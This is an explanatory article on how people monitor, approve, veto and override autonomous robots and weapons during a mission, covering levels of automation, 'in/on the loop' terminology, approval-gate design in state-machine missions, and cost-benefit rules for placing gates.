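# Human monitoring and override of autonomous robots during a mission

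## What it means to reduce a robot's autonomy

An autonomous robot performs a task and makes the decisions within it without a person's input at the time. Some robots can carry out a whole mission this way. For example, a drone can take off, search an area and fly home, or a delivery robot can cross a neighbourhood to a customer's door. The people responsible for such a robot may still want to keep some decisions for themselves. They can make it wait for permission before a dangerous step, or let it carry on while a person, called the supervisor, watches and is ready to stop it. Armed forces supervise drones and air-defence weapons this way, and companies supervise warehouse and delivery robots.

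Reducing a robot's autonomy means giving some of its decisions back to a person. Autonomy belongs to separate functions, such as steering, searching or firing, so a designer can give a person control of one function and leave the rest to the robot. An armed drone, for example, can fly and navigate by itself while an operator on the ground picks the target and fires. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called this arrangement shared control. By contrast, a land mine cannot move and may contain no mechanism more complex than a pressure plate, but once soldiers have laid it, no person decides whom it strikes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) therefore classes mines as autonomous weapons, but not weapons that only navigate by themselves.

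People most want to keep control of the critical functions. For weapons, the ICRC defines these as selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and attacking includes any use of force against the target. The ICRC (2026) now defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This wording is close to that of the US Department of Defense directive quoted in Sari (2026). Such a weapon can still have a supervisor. According to the ICRC, operators watch almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

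The idea also applies to robots without weapons, where a critical function is any function that can cause grave or irreversible harm if the robot performs it wrongly. For a delivery robot, crossing a road is a critical function, but choosing which side of an empty pavement to use is not.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The engineering theory behind reducing a robot's autonomy goes back at least to the 1970s, when Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on undersea machines. An operator could steer such a machine by hand from the surface, which is called teleoperation. Sheridan's alternative was supervisory control, in which a computer on the machine senses and acts by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally gives new instructions or takes the controls. An experimental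 arm at Sheridan's laboratory worked from stored commands, such as a list for taking a nut off a bolt. The operator could stop the arm with a button or take back control by pulling on the control stick.

Supervisory control suits places where signals take a long time to arrive, such as outer space and the deep sea. A person steering a robot with a long delay reacts to errors that have already changed. If the robot handles the fast corrections itself, the delay affects only the person's occasional instructions.

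Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The scale became widely known in the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed two decades later. In paraphrase it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
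|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
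| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

For a robot on a mission, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. The supervisor may see the same picture and the same two buttons at both levels, but doing nothing prevents the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the supervisor learns of an action only after the robot has taken it, when it may be too late to correct.

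The roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted the scale to weapons in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) and kept this boundary. His five levels include one at which a person must approve each attack and one at which a person has "restricted time to veto". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted the list with small changes. At their veto level, a human supervises the weapon and "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack". This wording is broader but omits the time limit, which matters because the power to abort is of little use to someone who has only two seconds to use it.

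Sharkey considers both of these levels unacceptable for weapons. People who only approve a machine's choice tend to accept it without looking for contrary evidence (automation bias), and a short veto period leaves no time for doubt. Sharkey wants a person to deliberate about the target before starting any attack, or at least to choose from a list of targets with enough time to think. The ICRC was less strict: it preferred direct human control of targeting but accepted that supervision may be effective if the operator has enough time to choose among proposed options, take back control or switch the weapon off before it fires. Both agree that asking for a person's permission does little good unless that person has time to think.

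### Four stages of one task

The ten-level scale describes how a choice gets made, but engineers soon used it to grade entire machines. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprinted the table from the 2000 paper under the heading "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", and selecting decisions and actions is only one part of what a robot does.

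Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

A robot might patrol a storage yard at night and find an intruder. It acquires information without help, sweeping its cameras and turning them towards anything that moves. Its software also analyses the images without help, classifying the shape as a person, comparing the face with those of the staff on shift and finding no match. The owner has reduced the robot's autonomy to level 5 at the deciding stage. The robot could follow the person, play a warning or lock the gate. It proposes the warning and waits for the supervisor to agree, then drives to a suitable spot and plays the recording on its own. A single autonomy level for the whole robot would not show that a person has a say only at the deciding stage.

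The owner can also decide which individual actions need approval. Following someone at a distance does little harm, so the robot might do that without asking. Locking the gate could trap someone in a fire, so the robot might always need approval to do that.

Weapons show the same division. In a 2017 survey cited by the ICRC, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In another 50, the machine recognised targets automatically and a person decided whether to attack. Some countries had also acquired border and perimeter sentry guns that found and selected human targets by themselves but needed a person's authorization to fire.

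A supervisor who controls only the decision still depends on the robot for the observations and interpretation that lead to it. The supervisor of the patrol robot sees only what the camera framed, with a label the software chose. If the staff list is out of date and the software wrongly labels someone an "intruder", the supervisor sees that label presented as fact. For the supervisor to catch such errors before approving an action, the designer has to provide the raw picture or other evidence that does not pass through the same software.

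### In, on and out of the loop

Outside engineering, most people describe these arrangements as having a human in, on or out of the loop, which is the cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, processes the data and acts. With a human in the loop, the robot cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself unless a person watching it intervenes. With the human out of the loop, the robot acts and nobody can approve or intervene.

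Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into these three groups. It also cautioned that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon if the supervision is too limited, a point that later users of the terms often omit. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, applied two of the terms to robots in general. A robot with a human in the loop works for a while, then halts and waits for a command, while a robot with a human on the loop can finish the job as a person monitors it. Nahavandi's example of a robot with a human on the loop is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles. Once the crew has switched it on, it searches, tracks and fires by itself, and the supervisor has an abort button.

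Experts apply these phrases differently to the same machine. Nahavandi classed the American Patriot air-defence missile as in-the-loop because it does not fire until an operator confirms. Sharkey used Patriot as an example of a system that gives its operator little time to veto an attack, citing its destruction of a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war, which killed three aircrew. Patriot has both an automatic mode and a mode in which an operator must order each shot, so neither label fits it all the time.

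Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop also depends on where the loop begins and ends. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case against this whole vocabulary, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver of the same car is in the loop if the loop includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The same problem arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside fighter jets. The pilot gives an order, and the uncrewed aircraft works out the details. Some would say the pilot is on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described a human who only gives the initial order as out of it.

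DiNapoli also objected that the phrases set no minimum for the person's involvement. An officer who studies the evidence for ten minutes and one who presses "yes" after a second are both "in the loop". The vocabulary draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system and set its limits, and it makes policymakers more likely to add a person at the end and consider the matter settled.

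In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title word, on the model of "greenwashing", for language that makes a system look good by mentioning a human without explaining what the human does. They usefully distinguish two meanings of "loop". Someone kept in the loop by a colleague receives information but isn't normally expected to act. In a control loop, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the machinery. A developer can give a human only information and let the public imagine that the human has control.

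Wilson and colleagues aimed this argument at software that makes or recommends decisions in areas such as healthcare and finance, and they exempted robots from part of it. They considered Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control a real loop because the person's commands travel back to the machine. That exemption covers the design, but a robot's supervisor can still receive information without being able to control the robot in time. The video may arrive perfectly while the stop command arrives after the robot has acted. A supervisor may also have a working stop button but too poor a picture to know when to press it. The ICRC named three things that a person on the loop needs: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls.

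Human supervision does not guarantee better decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was already better than the human. The studies did not test supervisors who guard against rare disasters, so they do not settle whether supervision improves a robot's decisions, but they are a reason to test how well a supervisor performs.

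The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are still useful when attached to a single named action, because the reader then knows what happens if the supervisor does nothing. "Human in the loop for locking the gate, on the loop for following" is a clear specification, unlike "a human-in-the-loop robot." Even DiNapoli allowed that loops may help describe isolated, well-defined decision cycles. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, uses "in the loop" more strictly to mean that a human gives input at every stage. A reader who meets the phrase in a contract or policy should therefore check which action it covers.

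### Approving, vetoing and overriding

During a mission, a supervisor can approve an action, veto it or override the robot. Approving means giving permission at an approval gate, a point where the robot stops and waits for it. Vetoing means cancelling an action the robot has announced while it can still be stopped, a period called the veto window. Overriding means replacing the robot's own decision with a command, by stopping it, redirecting it or taking manual control. An override doesn't require an announcement from the robot, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unprompted.

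Suppose the supervisor of the patrol robot is away from the desk. If the warning needs approval, the robot waits without sounding it, and the intruder may leave with the goods. If the supervisor has only a veto, the warning sounds when the countdown ends. If the supervisor has only an override, the robot does whatever it decided to do, and nobody finds out until later. Many systems combine these powers, for instance by requiring approval before one dangerous action and allowing an override throughout.

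All three ways of reducing autonomy require a communication link and a person's working time, which the robot may have been bought to save. An approval gate also makes the robot slower. A designer accepts these drawbacks because the person may know things that the robot does not, for example that a contractor has permission to work in the yard tonight. The ICRC contrasted the broad awareness and judgement of humans with the speed and accuracy of machines, and noted that humans also tire and lose attention. With weapons, a further reason is that a person who approves each attack knows, or can at least find out, exactly what the weapon will strike, and when and where, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not.

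A rough calculation shows why designers usually require human approval only for critical functions. Suppose a robot proposes a wrong action once in 200 times, and the supervisor catches 60% of these errors. Over 1,000 proposals, the robot makes five errors and the supervisor stops three. If each wait for approval costs one dollar in wages and lost time, the owner pays $1,000 to prevent three errors, or about $333 per error. That is far too much to pay to prevent a wrong turn in an empty aisle, but very little to prevent a crushed foot. The actual cost is somewhat higher because supervisors also reject some correct actions.

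There may be too little time for a human to approve an action, even when it could cause grave harm. In 2020 testimony quoted by DiNapoli, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air-defence command, told US senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act "at the speed of relevance". A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. With the Phalanx, the crew makes its main decision earlier, when it chooses whether to switch the gun on.

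## Dividing a mission into phases and choosing where a person decides

Most missions have no single switch like the one on the Phalanx, so engineers have to work out where the danger begins. They can do this by dividing the mission into phases, each with its own goal, limits and conditions for moving on.

### Missions as state machines

A finite-state machine is a system, such as a traffic light, that is always in exactly one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. For a robot, each phase of the mission is a state. A delivery robot's phases might be driving along the pavement, waiting at a kerb, crossing the road and handing over a parcel. Every phase ends in an outcome, and a rule called a transition leads from that outcome to the next phase. A robot waiting at the kerb starts to cross if it finds a gap in the traffic, or looks for another route if roadworks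 block the crossing.

In mathematical terms, the transitions form a function δ, which takes a phase and its outcome and gives the next phase:

δ(waiting at the kerb, road clear) = crossing

An approval gate is an extra condition on a transition. Once the designer adds one, a clear road is no longer enough:

δ(waiting at the kerb, road clear, approved) = crossing

δ(waiting at the kerb, road clear, not approved) = waiting at the kerb

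The other transitions stay the same, so the robot loses autonomy only over crossing. Some designers draw the request for permission as a separate short phase that succeeds when the person agrees, but the robot behaves the same either way.

In general, a gate belongs at the last point where the robot can still wait safely, which here is the kerb. If the gate were in the middle of the road, the robot would have to wait among cars. The robot could wait safely one street earlier, but a decision made there would be useless because the traffic would have changed by the time the robot arrived.

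### Orders that a commander can read

A group at the Naval Postgraduate School, mainly Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee, has developed this approach for military robots. Their software design, the Rational Behavior Model, has three levels modeled on the chain of command on a crewed submarine. The strategic level chooses the next phase, as a captain would. The tactical level handles the watch officers' tasks, such as following a search pattern, and the execution level runs the rudders, thrusters and sensors. After ordering a phase, the strategic level waits until the tactical level reports how it ended. Approval gates fit at the strategic level, where a person can allow or forbid a search without knowing how the robot moves its rudders.

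The group's first vehicle, Phoenix, was a robot submarine about six feet long that went to sea in the mid-1990s. It chose its actions by logical reasoning from a set of rules and facts. Phoenix worked well, but *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) explains that nobody can prove in general that such reasoning will carry out a given mission correctly. For Aries, its larger successor, the group switched to a state machine and could check every possible outcome.

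Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012), in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, demonstrated the method on a small example. They wrote orders in plain English for an underwater vehicle that searches two areas, takes a sample of the water or seabed and meets a second vehicle. The orders amount to this state machine:

| Phase | Next phase after success | Next phase after failure |
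|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | 2 | 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | 3 | 5 |
| 3. Search area B | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in area C | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

A person can rehearse orders this short at a keyboard. The computer issues each command, and the person types in whether it succeeded. Only phases 1, 2 and 5 need an answer, because phases 3 and 4 lead to the same next phase whether they succeed or fail. Three yes-or-no answers could combine in eight ways, but the vehicle never tries to take a sample if its search of area A fails, which leaves six. Brutzman and colleagues reviewed all six and found that the program did what they had intended.

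The rehearsal also raised doubts about the orders. If the vehicle fails to get a sample in area A, it goes home, although it could have tried area B. If it succeeds, it carries on, although it may already have what the mission required. The program had followed the orders, and only a higher authority could say whether they contained a mistake. This is a strong argument for readable orders, because a check of the code alone would have found nothing wrong.

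### Constraints and the third outcome

Sometimes a robot can finish a phase only by breaking a rule. The group therefore added a third outcome, the exception, for cases where the robot has broken a constraint or is about to. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) gives no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples of constraints. An exception can also mean that a phase has run out of time, or that the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded.

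Some constraints apply to the whole mission and others only to certain phases. In one version of the search mission, the vehicle's safety equipment must work throughout. While searching, the vehicle must also stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. If it cannot, this is treated as an exception, which leads to a different phase from an ordinary failure. The vehicle might search somewhere else after finding nothing, but it might have to go home after straying towards a shipping lane.

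The constraints in the 2012 example were simpler. If the vehicle could not search area A ethically, it had to skip ahead to the meeting in area C, and if a later phase raised the same problem, it had to abort. Adding these constraints increased the number of yes-or-no questions from three to eight. Eight answers can combine in 256 ways, but most runs end long before the eighth question, so only 19 sequences were possible. The researchers checked all 19 by hand.

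The group gives such orders to different robots in a common format, the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language. Each entry names a goal, the area where it applies and the next goal after each outcome. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, Brutzman (2020) proposed that an officer should be able to read the orders and say "yes I understand and approve this human-robot mission", or say that a human team could carry out the same orders. If the officer cannot, the orders probably need more work.

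Software then checks the orders for errors that a reader might miss. The group wrote an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of goals, constraints, vehicles and the relations between them. A program can use the ontology's rules to find contradictions before launch. One rule is that a mission must start with exactly one goal.

Brutzman listed two of the most important rules as impossible to express in the logic the group chose: a vehicle must be able to achieve every goal in its mission, and it must be able to recognise every constraint. A no-go zone does not protect anyone if the robot cannot tell whether it is inside. Formal logic can confirm that the orders require permission before an attack, but not that the robot will recognise a hospital ship. Ordinary software could compare a mission's constraints with a list of the vehicle's abilities, but someone still has to test whether the list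 is accurate.

### The "Sailor Overboard" mission

The group's basic test mission is a rescue. A sailor falls off a ship, and a flying or floating robot helps the crew find the sailor and keep track of them. Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, divided it into eight phases, the last three of which are ways for the mission to end:

| Phase | What the robot does |
|---|---|
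| 1. Deploy and launch | Leaves the ship as an immediate response to the alarm |
| 2. Rendezvous | Goes straight to the sailor's best known location |
| 3. Search | Looks for the sailor and marks the position if it is unknown or keeps getting lost |
| 4. Track | Watches the sailor until they are safe, without getting in the rescuers' way |
| 5. Proceed to recovery | Goes to where the ship can pick it up |
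| 6. End after success | Halts and prepares for pickup |
| 7. End after failure | Halts and switches on a beacon, because it can no longer operate |
| 8. End after an exception | Halts and waits for orders, because of an unexpected problem |

In phase 1, either a person decides to launch the robot or the alarm launches it automatically. An earlier sketch of the mission left this choice open. The robot needs no permission in phases 2 and 3. If it searches the wrong patch of sea, it can move on to another, but the sailor could die while it waits for approval.

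The main danger comes in phase 4, when ships, aircraft and perhaps other robots gather around the sailor. Even here, the designers did not require approval. The supervisor can order the robot to stand off if it gets in the way, or take manual control. This override is practical because the robot works close to the ship, where the supervisor can react at once. In phase 5 the rescue is over, so delay matters less, and a supervisor could hold the robot back until the ship is ready. In phases 6 to 8 the robot has stopped and takes no new action until people collect it or give it orders.

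### A mission that may end in an attack

Approval gates appear in the group's piracy mission, in which an armed robot defends a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The robot can launch, travel to the area, find the merchant ship and follow it from beyond small-arms range, all without threatening anyone. People can direct it from one task to the next by radio or make those decisions before launch.

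The robot then prepares for a confrontation. It confirms what its orders allow, passes close enough to photograph the nearby boats, and classifies each one as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. These steps expose the robot to gunfire but do little harm to anyone else, so they need no separate approval. The robot sends its classifications to the human commander, who must confirm them before anyone can authorise lethal force.

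Brutzman and McGhee put another decision before the first warning, because a warning may provoke the pirates. If the decision is to go ahead, the robot informs the merchant crew, warns the pirates by loudspeaker, flashing light, siren, smoke and radio, and watches how they respond. Human commanders can escalate to a warning shot, but the counterattack can begin only after a person has authorised lethal force.

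Once the attack begins, the robot has more freedom. It picks the boats that pose the greatest and closest threat, shoots to disable or kill, and repeats this while the authorisation lasts. People watching can interrupt or override it. In the previous section's terms, a human is in the loop for starting the attack but only on the loop for each shot. A commander who wants to approve every target would need another gate inside the attack phase. If the robot runs low on ammunition, someone must also decide whether it fights on or saves its last rounds.

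The command language had no ready-made way to express these gates. Its twelve goal types included searching, patrolling and attacking, but not asking for permission, so the mission diagrams represent most of the gates as radio transmissions. In their 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues recommended a proper checkpoint, which would make gates easier to find for an officer reading the orders and for software checking that none is missing.

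### Tests at sea and in simulation

Phoenix and Aries showed that robots can carry out phased missions in the open ocean, but neither vehicle's software included ethical constraints, which the group tested only in simulation. In the "Sailor Overboard" tests, a person and a simulated robot worked through the eight phases on a computer. The group also laid out its test missions in a graphical simulator. Brutzman and colleagues left field experiments for future work. The demonstration on the project's web page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, is a playback of simulations.

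The exhaustive checks work only if a mission has no loops, because a robot that can repeat a phase could produce endless sequences of outcomes. The piracy mission has loops because the robot keeps observing, warning and attacking until something changes. The group deals with this by ending each loop after a set time or number of repetitions, or when fuel runs low. In 2020, it still planned to add automatic testing of every choice in every mission.

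These tests check whether a robot follows its orders. They do not measure how often a commander would confirm a wrong classification or refuse a justified attack, and both rates matter when deciding whether a gate is worthwhile.

### Control levels on autonomous ships

*Roboethics and the Collision Regulations* (Ogg, 2018) describes a comparable scheme in civilian shipping, a voluntary code from the industry body Maritime UK for autonomous vessels up to 24 metres long. In 2018, the code had six levels of control: manned, operated, directed, delegated, monitored and autonomous.

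These levels resemble Sheridan's scale, but the code allowed a ship's level to differ between functions and to change with time and location during a voyage. For example, people ashore could monitor a ship as it navigated by itself (level 4) while an operator remotely steered an underwater vehicle launched from it (level 1). The same ship might navigate by itself in open water and hand over to an operator before entering a harbour. In a state machine, the designer would specify a control level for each function in each phase.

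Ogg, who has investigated collisions for shipowners and insurers, distrusted the combination in which a machine navigates while a person stands by to intervene. Ogg argued that the person may suddenly have to work out what has gone wrong inside a system that is hard to understand. This is a good reason to plan changes of control. An operator who knows that the ship will hand over control at the harbour entrance can study the traffic beforehand, unlike one who takes over because the navigation has failed.

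### Choosing where to put a gate

The rescue and piracy missions suggest several criteria for placing a gate. The most obvious is severity, so designers usually require approval only for critical functions. Another is reversibility. If a warehouse robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, a supervisor who notices an hour later can send the robot back for it. When a mistake is easy to undo, monitoring and override are usually less burdensome than a gate.

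The person deciding at a gate also needs enough time to think. A robot following a pirate boat can often keep its distance while the commander studies the photographs. Where time is short, the designer can move the decision to an earlier phase, as with the Phalanx, or settle for a veto or override instead of a gate.

The supervisor must also have a working link to the robot when it reaches the gate. If an underwater robot will lose contact when it dives, the designer can put the gate at the surface. For this reason, Brutzman and colleagues allow people to give some authorisations before the mission, although the commander then decides with older information.

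Finally, a gate is most useful when the person knows something that the robot does not. In the group's hospital-ship mission, an enemy hides transmitters on a hospital ship so that it gives off the signals of an attacker. In one version, a swarm of defending robots responds automatically and damages or sinks the ship. In the other, the robots classify the ship first and ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead. The designers wrote the refusal into the scenario, so the scenario shows why a gate could help but not how often a hurried officer would spot the trick. An officer who can see the hospital ship through a window has a much better chance than one who sees only the robot's signal readings.

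### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple rule can combine most of these criteria. Suppose a robot's intended action has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action would cause a loss L. If the robot has to ask a person first, the person stops a wrong action with probability h. The gate therefore prevents an average loss of p·h·L each time the robot reaches it.

The gate also has costs. The robot's action is right with probability 1 − p, and the person mistakenly blocks a right action with probability f. This wastes the value V that the action would have produced, at an average cost of (1 − p)·f·V. Every request also causes a delay, whether the person agrees or not. If D is the cost of that delay, including the person's time, the gate pays when:

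p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·V + D

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the robot is wrong once in 100 times (p = 0.01) and the person stops 70% of wrong actions (h = 0.7) but also blocks 5% of right ones (f = 0.05). A right action is worth $1,000 and each delay costs $50. The table compares two possible losses:

| | L = $10,000 | L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss prevented | $70 | $700 |
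| Average value of right actions blocked | $49.50 | $49.50 |
| Cost of delay | $50 | $50 |
| Net result per request | −$29.50 | +$600.50 |

The gate pays at the larger loss but not at the smaller one. The break-even point is a loss of about $14,200.

Whether the gate saves more than it costs depends heavily on the share of errors the person catches. If each missed error loses $20,000, a person who catches 70% of errors prevents an average loss of $140 per request, which exceeds the gate's cost of $99.50. If automation bias lowers that share to 40%, the gate prevents only $80 and costs more than it saves. If each missed error loses $100,000, the gate saves more than it costs even when the person catches just one error in nine.

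More reliable robots need fewer gates. If the robot were wrong only once in 1,000 times and nothing else changed, the break-even loss would rise to about $143,000. But an average error rate can be misleading because reliability varies with conditions. A delivery robot may cross quiet streets almost perfectly and do much worse in snow, so its owner might require approval only in snow. An enemy can also create the conditions in which a robot fails, as in the hospital-ship mission, and an error rate measured in peacetime would not include those failures.

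In the rule, severe and irreversible harm raises L, and urgency raises D. Better information should help the person catch more errors and block fewer correct actions. If the link is broken, no answer can arrive, so the designer has to compare the gate with whatever the robot would do without an answer.

### Gates that law or ethics may require

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The owner of a delivery robot pays for every delay, but a pedestrian suffers the injury if the robot crosses at the wrong moment. An owner who counts only the company's losses will set L too low and leave out gates that would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. A law can require those gates. It can also protect people from risks they never agreed to, even if allowing those risks would produce large total savings. Some people also do not accept that a death can be counted in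 such a sum.

Requiring a person to approve the use of weapons is meant to ensure accountability as well as catch errors. Brutzman and colleagues argued that only professional members of the armed forces have the moral capacity, legal responsibility and authority from society to direct lethal force. On this view, a human must authorise an attack even if the robot identifies targets more accurately than people do, because a robot cannot be held accountable for a death.

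That argument leaves open when the person has to decide. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argued that a system can remain under meaningful human control with nobody in or on the loop, provided that it extends its user's will and does not replace it. A commander might meet this condition by giving precise orders before launch, but would then have to foresee what the robot will encounter. In the piracy mission, authorising the attack in advance means anticipating fishing boats, fleeing crews and pirates who surrender. A commander who waits until the gate to decide can look at the photographs first.

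## Approval before the robot acts

A commander at a gate can study the photographs only if the robot sends them and can wait while the commander looks. The designer of a gate therefore has to plan each step of this short exchange between the robot and the person.

When the robot reaches the approval gate, it enters a safe state, a condition it can stay in with little risk. A delivery robot stops on the pavement, and a drone circles at a safe height. A robot carrying something must keep hold of it, and the software must store the unfinished task so that the robot can resume it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed the control software in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* so that a pause suspends the task but preserves its state.

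The robot sends a request containing its proposed action, the evidence for it and a deadline. At a kerb, the request might be "cross now", with live video of the road in both directions and a countdown. Qin and colleagues' software also gives the reason for the request and how risky the action is, and it logs the answer.

The person can approve the request, refuse it or do nothing until it expires. A refusal means that someone considered the request and rejected it, so the robot should not repeat it until something has changed. If the request expires, the robot can repeat it or send it to someone else.

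### When nobody answers

If an expired request counted as permission, the operator would only have a limited time to veto the action, and the robot would not need approval. An expired request for a critical function should therefore count as a refusal by default, but the robot cannot always wait long for an answer. If a circling drone has 20 minutes of battery left, needs 8 to fly home and must keep 2 in reserve, its request must expire within 10 minutes, and the drone must then fly home.

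A short deadline turns slow answers into refusals. Suppose a supervisor takes 20 seconds to answer on average, and the chance of taking longer than t seconds is e^(−t/20). Then 22% of answers would arrive after a 30-second deadline, 5% after a 60-second deadline, and about 1% after a 90-second deadline. When an approval arrives too late, the deadline has blocked the action just as a mistaken refusal would.

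Supervisors with several requests need to know which is most urgent. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain designed a display for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. It listed the missiles that could still reach a new target, with the time left to decide on each.

### How long an approval stays valid

An approval applies to the scene that the person saw, and the scene keeps changing. Suppose a delivery robot at a kerb sends a picture in which the nearest car is 250 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. The car will arrive in 18 seconds. The robot takes 8 seconds to cross, and the designer wants a 2-second margin, so the latest safe start, counted from the moment of the picture, is:

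18 − 8 − 2 = 8 seconds

For example, a robot's approval to cross a road might expire 8 seconds after the robot takes the picture it sends to the supervisor. If the picture takes half a second to arrive, the supervisor thinks for 5 seconds and the answer takes another half second to return, the robot has 2 seconds left to start crossing. After that it has to ask again with a new picture. If the designer started the 8 seconds when the supervisor pressed the button, the robot could set off 13.5 seconds after taking the picture and still be in the road when a car arrived.

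The same reasoning applies to weapons. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 42 metres in 30 seconds. If a weapon endangers people within 50 metres of the target and strikes 30 seconds after the picture was taken, the supervisor has to check that nobody in the picture is within 92 metres of the target.

A time limit on an approval cannot cover every change, because a child may step off the pavement a second after the approval is given. The robot therefore has to keep checking the conditions the approval depended on and stop if one of them fails.

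### One target or a whole class

A person can approve an attack on one particular boat, or on any pirate boat in an area for the next hour. With the broader approval, the robot decides which boats are pirates.

Suppose the area contains 3 pirate boats and 27 fishing boats. The robot recognises every pirate boat but mistakes 5% of fishing boats for pirates. If the commander approves attacks on pirate boats as a class, the robot will attack an average of 1.35 fishing boats. If it has to ask before each attack, it will send an average of 4.35 requests. A commander who catches 70% of the mistakes would reduce the average number of wrongful attacks to about 0.4. Individual approval prevents roughly one wrongful attack for every four or five decisions the commander makes.

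That trade-off is worthwhile unless the boats attack together and leave no time for separate decisions. In that case, the commander can at least narrow the class by reducing the area, shortening the period or limiting the number of attacks.

### Three gates that researchers have built

*Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (Al-Hussaini, Thakar et al., 2020) describes a robot arm on a moving base, built to tend machines in small factories. The team, which included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), required human approval before the robot acted. A fully autonomous robot might damage an expensive machine if its model of the workspace were wrong, while steering the robot by hand would take up much of an operator's time.

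The operator gives the robot a task, and the robot plans its movements and shows them in a simulation. The operator can approve the plan, give the robot more information to improve it, or steer the robot by hand where its model is too uncertain. In preliminary trials, non-experts quickly learned to use the system.

The simulation lets the operator see a bad movement before it happens. However, it can only show collisions with objects in the robot's model. If someone has left a toolbox on the floor and the model omits it, the simulated arm will pass through that spot without showing a collision. The operator therefore also needs a live view.

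*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a much quicker form of approval, for an arm that collects rocks on the Moon. The operator wears a headset that tracks eye movements. When the operator looks at a rock, the software highlights it, but the arm stays still until the operator presses a button. Without the button, the arm might reach for anything the operator glanced at. The arm then picks up the rock, lifts it 30 centimetres and holds it until the operator has chosen and confirmed a place to put it. The operator therefore approves each pickup and each placement separately.

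Sixteen people tried the system in virtual reality and also steered the same simulated arm with a joystick:

| | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 47.65 seconds | 18.43 seconds |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Successful placements, 30 cm square | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Successful placements, 10 cm square | 135 of 144 (93.8%) | 126 of 144 (87.5%) |

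The joystick worked better on the small square, probably because people could keep correcting the arm until they released the rock. He and colleagues suggested letting the operator take over for the final adjustment.

The results show that an arm that needs two approvals per rock can still be much faster than manual control. He and colleagues did not test an arm that chose rocks by itself, so they could not measure how many bad choices the approvals prevent. The simulator gave the arm the exact position of every rock, so the arm could not make the errors that a real camera might cause.

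Qin and colleagues kept their gate, a layer of software, separate from the software that plans the robot's actions. The planner can only propose an action. The gate compares the proposal with written rules and can accept, reject, postpone or change it, or refer it to a person. For example, it can reduce the arm's speed and grip near people. Commands reach the motors only through the gate.

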